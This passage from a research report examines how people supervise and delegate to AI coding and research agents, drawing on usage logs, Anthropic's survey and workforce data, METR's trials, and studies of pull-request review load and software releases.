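The sources differ most on supervision. Users of Computer stopped the agent in 3.7% of sessions, barely more often than they stopped Search, although Computer ran for far longer. Assuming one stop per affected session, they stopped it in about 0.7% of messages. Users stopped Claude Code in 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat and in 5% to 9% of turns in Anthropic's logs.

Yang and colleagues conclude that people largely trust Computer to finish, but people who start a 26-minute job and leave won't interrupt it whether they trust it or not. Computer also stops by itself much more often than Claude Code, which rarely stopped to ask in SWE-chat and so left programmers to catch more of the mistakes themselves. Computer asked for approval in 24% of sessions and asked the user an open question in 17%, so people could object without interrupting.

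The gap is just as wide for corrections after the agent has finished. Perplexity's researchers found signs of dissatisfaction, such as a correction or a repeated request, after 10.8% of Computer's responses. The figure for programmers in SWE-chat was about 46%. The figures come from different classifiers, and programmers may be more demanding. Programmers can also run the code and see it fail, while someone who receives a market report from Computer may not notice a wrong number. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that Computer makes fewer mistakes.

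Both the recorded sessions and Anthropic's logs show that people pay particular attention to plans. In 15% of the cases where a SWE-chat user interrupted an agent, the agent had just submitted a finished plan, although such submissions made up only about 0.1% of all tool calls.

Programmers pushed back on the agent's output about as often when vibe coding, where the agent writes all the code, as when they wrote some or all of it themselves. But they may have been reacting to how the program behaved rather than reading the code, and a program that appears to work can still have an unnoticed security flaw.

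## Surveys, workplace studies and measured output

Usage logs and public code show what people do with agents, but not what they expect from them or whether the results are useful. Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, covers expectations. Anthropic could link the answers to each person's use of Claude, so it could also check whether people who hand over more work have different expectations.

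### What heavy delegators expect

Anthropic contacted a random sample of Claude users. For each person who responded, it randomly selected up to 20 sessions from mid-May to early June, across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. It then calculated each person's automation share, the percentage of sessions in which they handed the task over to Claude. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, leaving about 9,700 people.

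Twenty sessions give only a rough measure. Someone who automates exactly half of their work could easily show a share anywhere from 30% to 70%. But random errors like these usually weaken relationships in the data, so the errors are unlikely to have created the relationships Anthropic found.

Survey respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in a year. Nearly six in ten gave a higher answer for next year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People with a higher automation share gave higher answers to both questions, as did people who did more of their work in Claude Code. They may have learned what Claude can do by delegating to it, or they may have delegated because they already thought it capable.

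People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers concerned judgement and knowledge of context. Claude Code users also tend to make such decisions themselves.

Respondents who delegated more were also more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work in the survey, including job security. The link was strongest for pay and the ability to find a new job.

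Enthusiasm for AI could make people both delegate more and feel more optimistic, so this doesn't show that delegating causes optimism. Suppose 100 enthusiasts and 100 sceptics take the survey. Sixty of the enthusiasts and 20 of the sceptics delegate heavily, and 70% of enthusiasts and 30% of sceptics expect AI to raise their pay, however they use it. Although delegating has no effect on optimism in this example, 48 of the 80 heavy delegators (60%) are optimistic, compared with 52 of the other 120 people (43%).

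Anthropic acknowledges this possibility. It treats how long people have used Claude.ai as a sign of enthusiasm, and found that controlling for this barely changed the results. The test is weak because long-standing users delegate less on Claude.ai, whereas they should delegate more if long use indicated enthusiasm and enthusiasm led people to delegate.

The sample also differs from the working population. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. People who gave up on Claude because they did not find it useful are missing, and they would probably have been less optimistic.

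Most respondents said AI had improved the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work. About two thirds said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated heavily were no less likely to say so. These are self-reports, and people can misjudge both their skills and their speed.

### A trial that became hard to run

METR found such an error in a randomised trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's summary.

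Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to save them time. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 2% to 40% longer, according to a participant's account on domenic.me. The result also comes from early tools used by people who knew their projects very well, so it is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. It is still a good reason not to treat the survey's 86% as a measurement.

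METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) judged the data unreliable. More and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. For example, if AI would save half of the programmers 40% of their time and the other half nothing, the true average saving would be 20%, but the trial would find no saving if everyone in the first half declined.

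METR thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without these tools even for part of a study, and their refusals may be the more informative result.

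### Six agent hours for every human hour

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. In a study of Anthropic's workforce published in October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues showed how much changed in the year after the survey. They focused mainly on hiring, where the junior share of new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, but also measured what agents did.

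Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents began working more hours than employees in March 2026. By August, agents worked about six hours for every hour their human handlers worked. In the research teams, the figure was 19 hours. For someone who works 40 hours a week, a ratio of six means 240 agent hours a week, or one to two agents running day and night, and a ratio of 19 means four or five agents.

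Agent hours, like token counts, don't measure how much useful work got done. Output per employee also grew, but at very different rates across the company.

| Output per employee | May 2026 as a multiple of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Code commits per engineer | 5.1 |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |
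| Invoices processed per accounts payable employee | 1.4 |

Output grew most where an agent can produce the thing being counted. An agent can write a commit or a query by itself, but it can't close a deal without a customer or make a hire without a candidate. Some of the growth probably had other causes. Demand for Claude was growing so fast that salespeople would have closed more deals even without agents.

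The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters produced much more code afterwards. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports their warning that more code isn't necessarily better code. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports that they also don't treat higher output as proof that the business performs better.

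People's attention had become the main constraint. Claude spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. In a one-hour session, that means about 12 minutes of work and 48 of waiting. Doubling the model's speed would shorten the session by about 6 minutes, compared with 24 if the person responded twice as fast.

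Some of that waiting is harmless, because the person may be at lunch or busy with another agent. But one engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Staff would need so long to read everything their agents produce that much of it probably goes unread.

Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, are unusually well placed to use agents, so these ratios probably reflect very heavy adoption rather than typical use.

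### A firm that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied heavy adoption at a firm that doesn't develop frontier models. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without usage limits. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

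The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they began using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The raw doubling is larger because it includes everything else that raised output across the company. Two stricter methods gave multiples of about 1.14 and 1.18, and the 1.18 estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI very probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers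 chose when to start using it and how much to use it.

A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and took about nine months to double. The announcement itself had little effect.

The evidence suggests that people did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, though a target like this can encourage it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

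Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Part of the increase came from developers switching from Cursor, which the company dropped in February. The $856 works out at about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with the cost of a programmer's time.

The larger burden fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The table shows what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, based on the study's percentages.

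| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore did more careful reviewing than before, but far less than the extra code required. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers covered much of the gap, checking 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

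Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

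The gain at the company also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That fits METR's early trial, in which programmers worked on mature projects, and the much higher use of agents in new GitHub projects. The difference suggests that companies with a lot of old software would gain less. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because this company was well placed to benefit.

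### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond merged pull requests and followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to the release of new software versions. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

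The table shows the percentage change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column shows what agents produced on their own as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
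| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – |

The study's best-known result is that AI tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The 180% is roughly the sum of all three columns, including agents working alone, while the 30% excludes those agents, which can't release software themselves. Without them, commits still rose by about 145%, far more than releases.

The release figures are also the least certain. They cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and they vary widely between products. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly changed among users of Codex or GitHub's supervised agent. A release can also contain more changes than it used to, so 30% more releases could mean more than 30% more finished work.

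Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of A, and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

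(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts a 54% increase in files, close to the measured 51%. Applying it four more times gives a 9% increase in releases, compared with a measured 10%. The match is close partly because the researchers chose the two parameters to fit these results.

Under the formula, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, so on this model they must have done more than write lines of code faster. Demirer and colleagues likewise conclude that agents help directly at later stages, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of those stages. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that people still have to step in for some technical tasks that AI does badly.

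The two studies of developer output give different explanations for why gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, which suggests that people need practice. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the gains of early Claude Code users jumped after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Neither study can establish which explanation is right, because people were gaining experience while the models improved.

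More software is reaching the public, but there is little sign that people are using more of it. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But together, each month's new apps received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be harder to find among so many. The study can't show which, and it doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where an agent's work can also be valuable.
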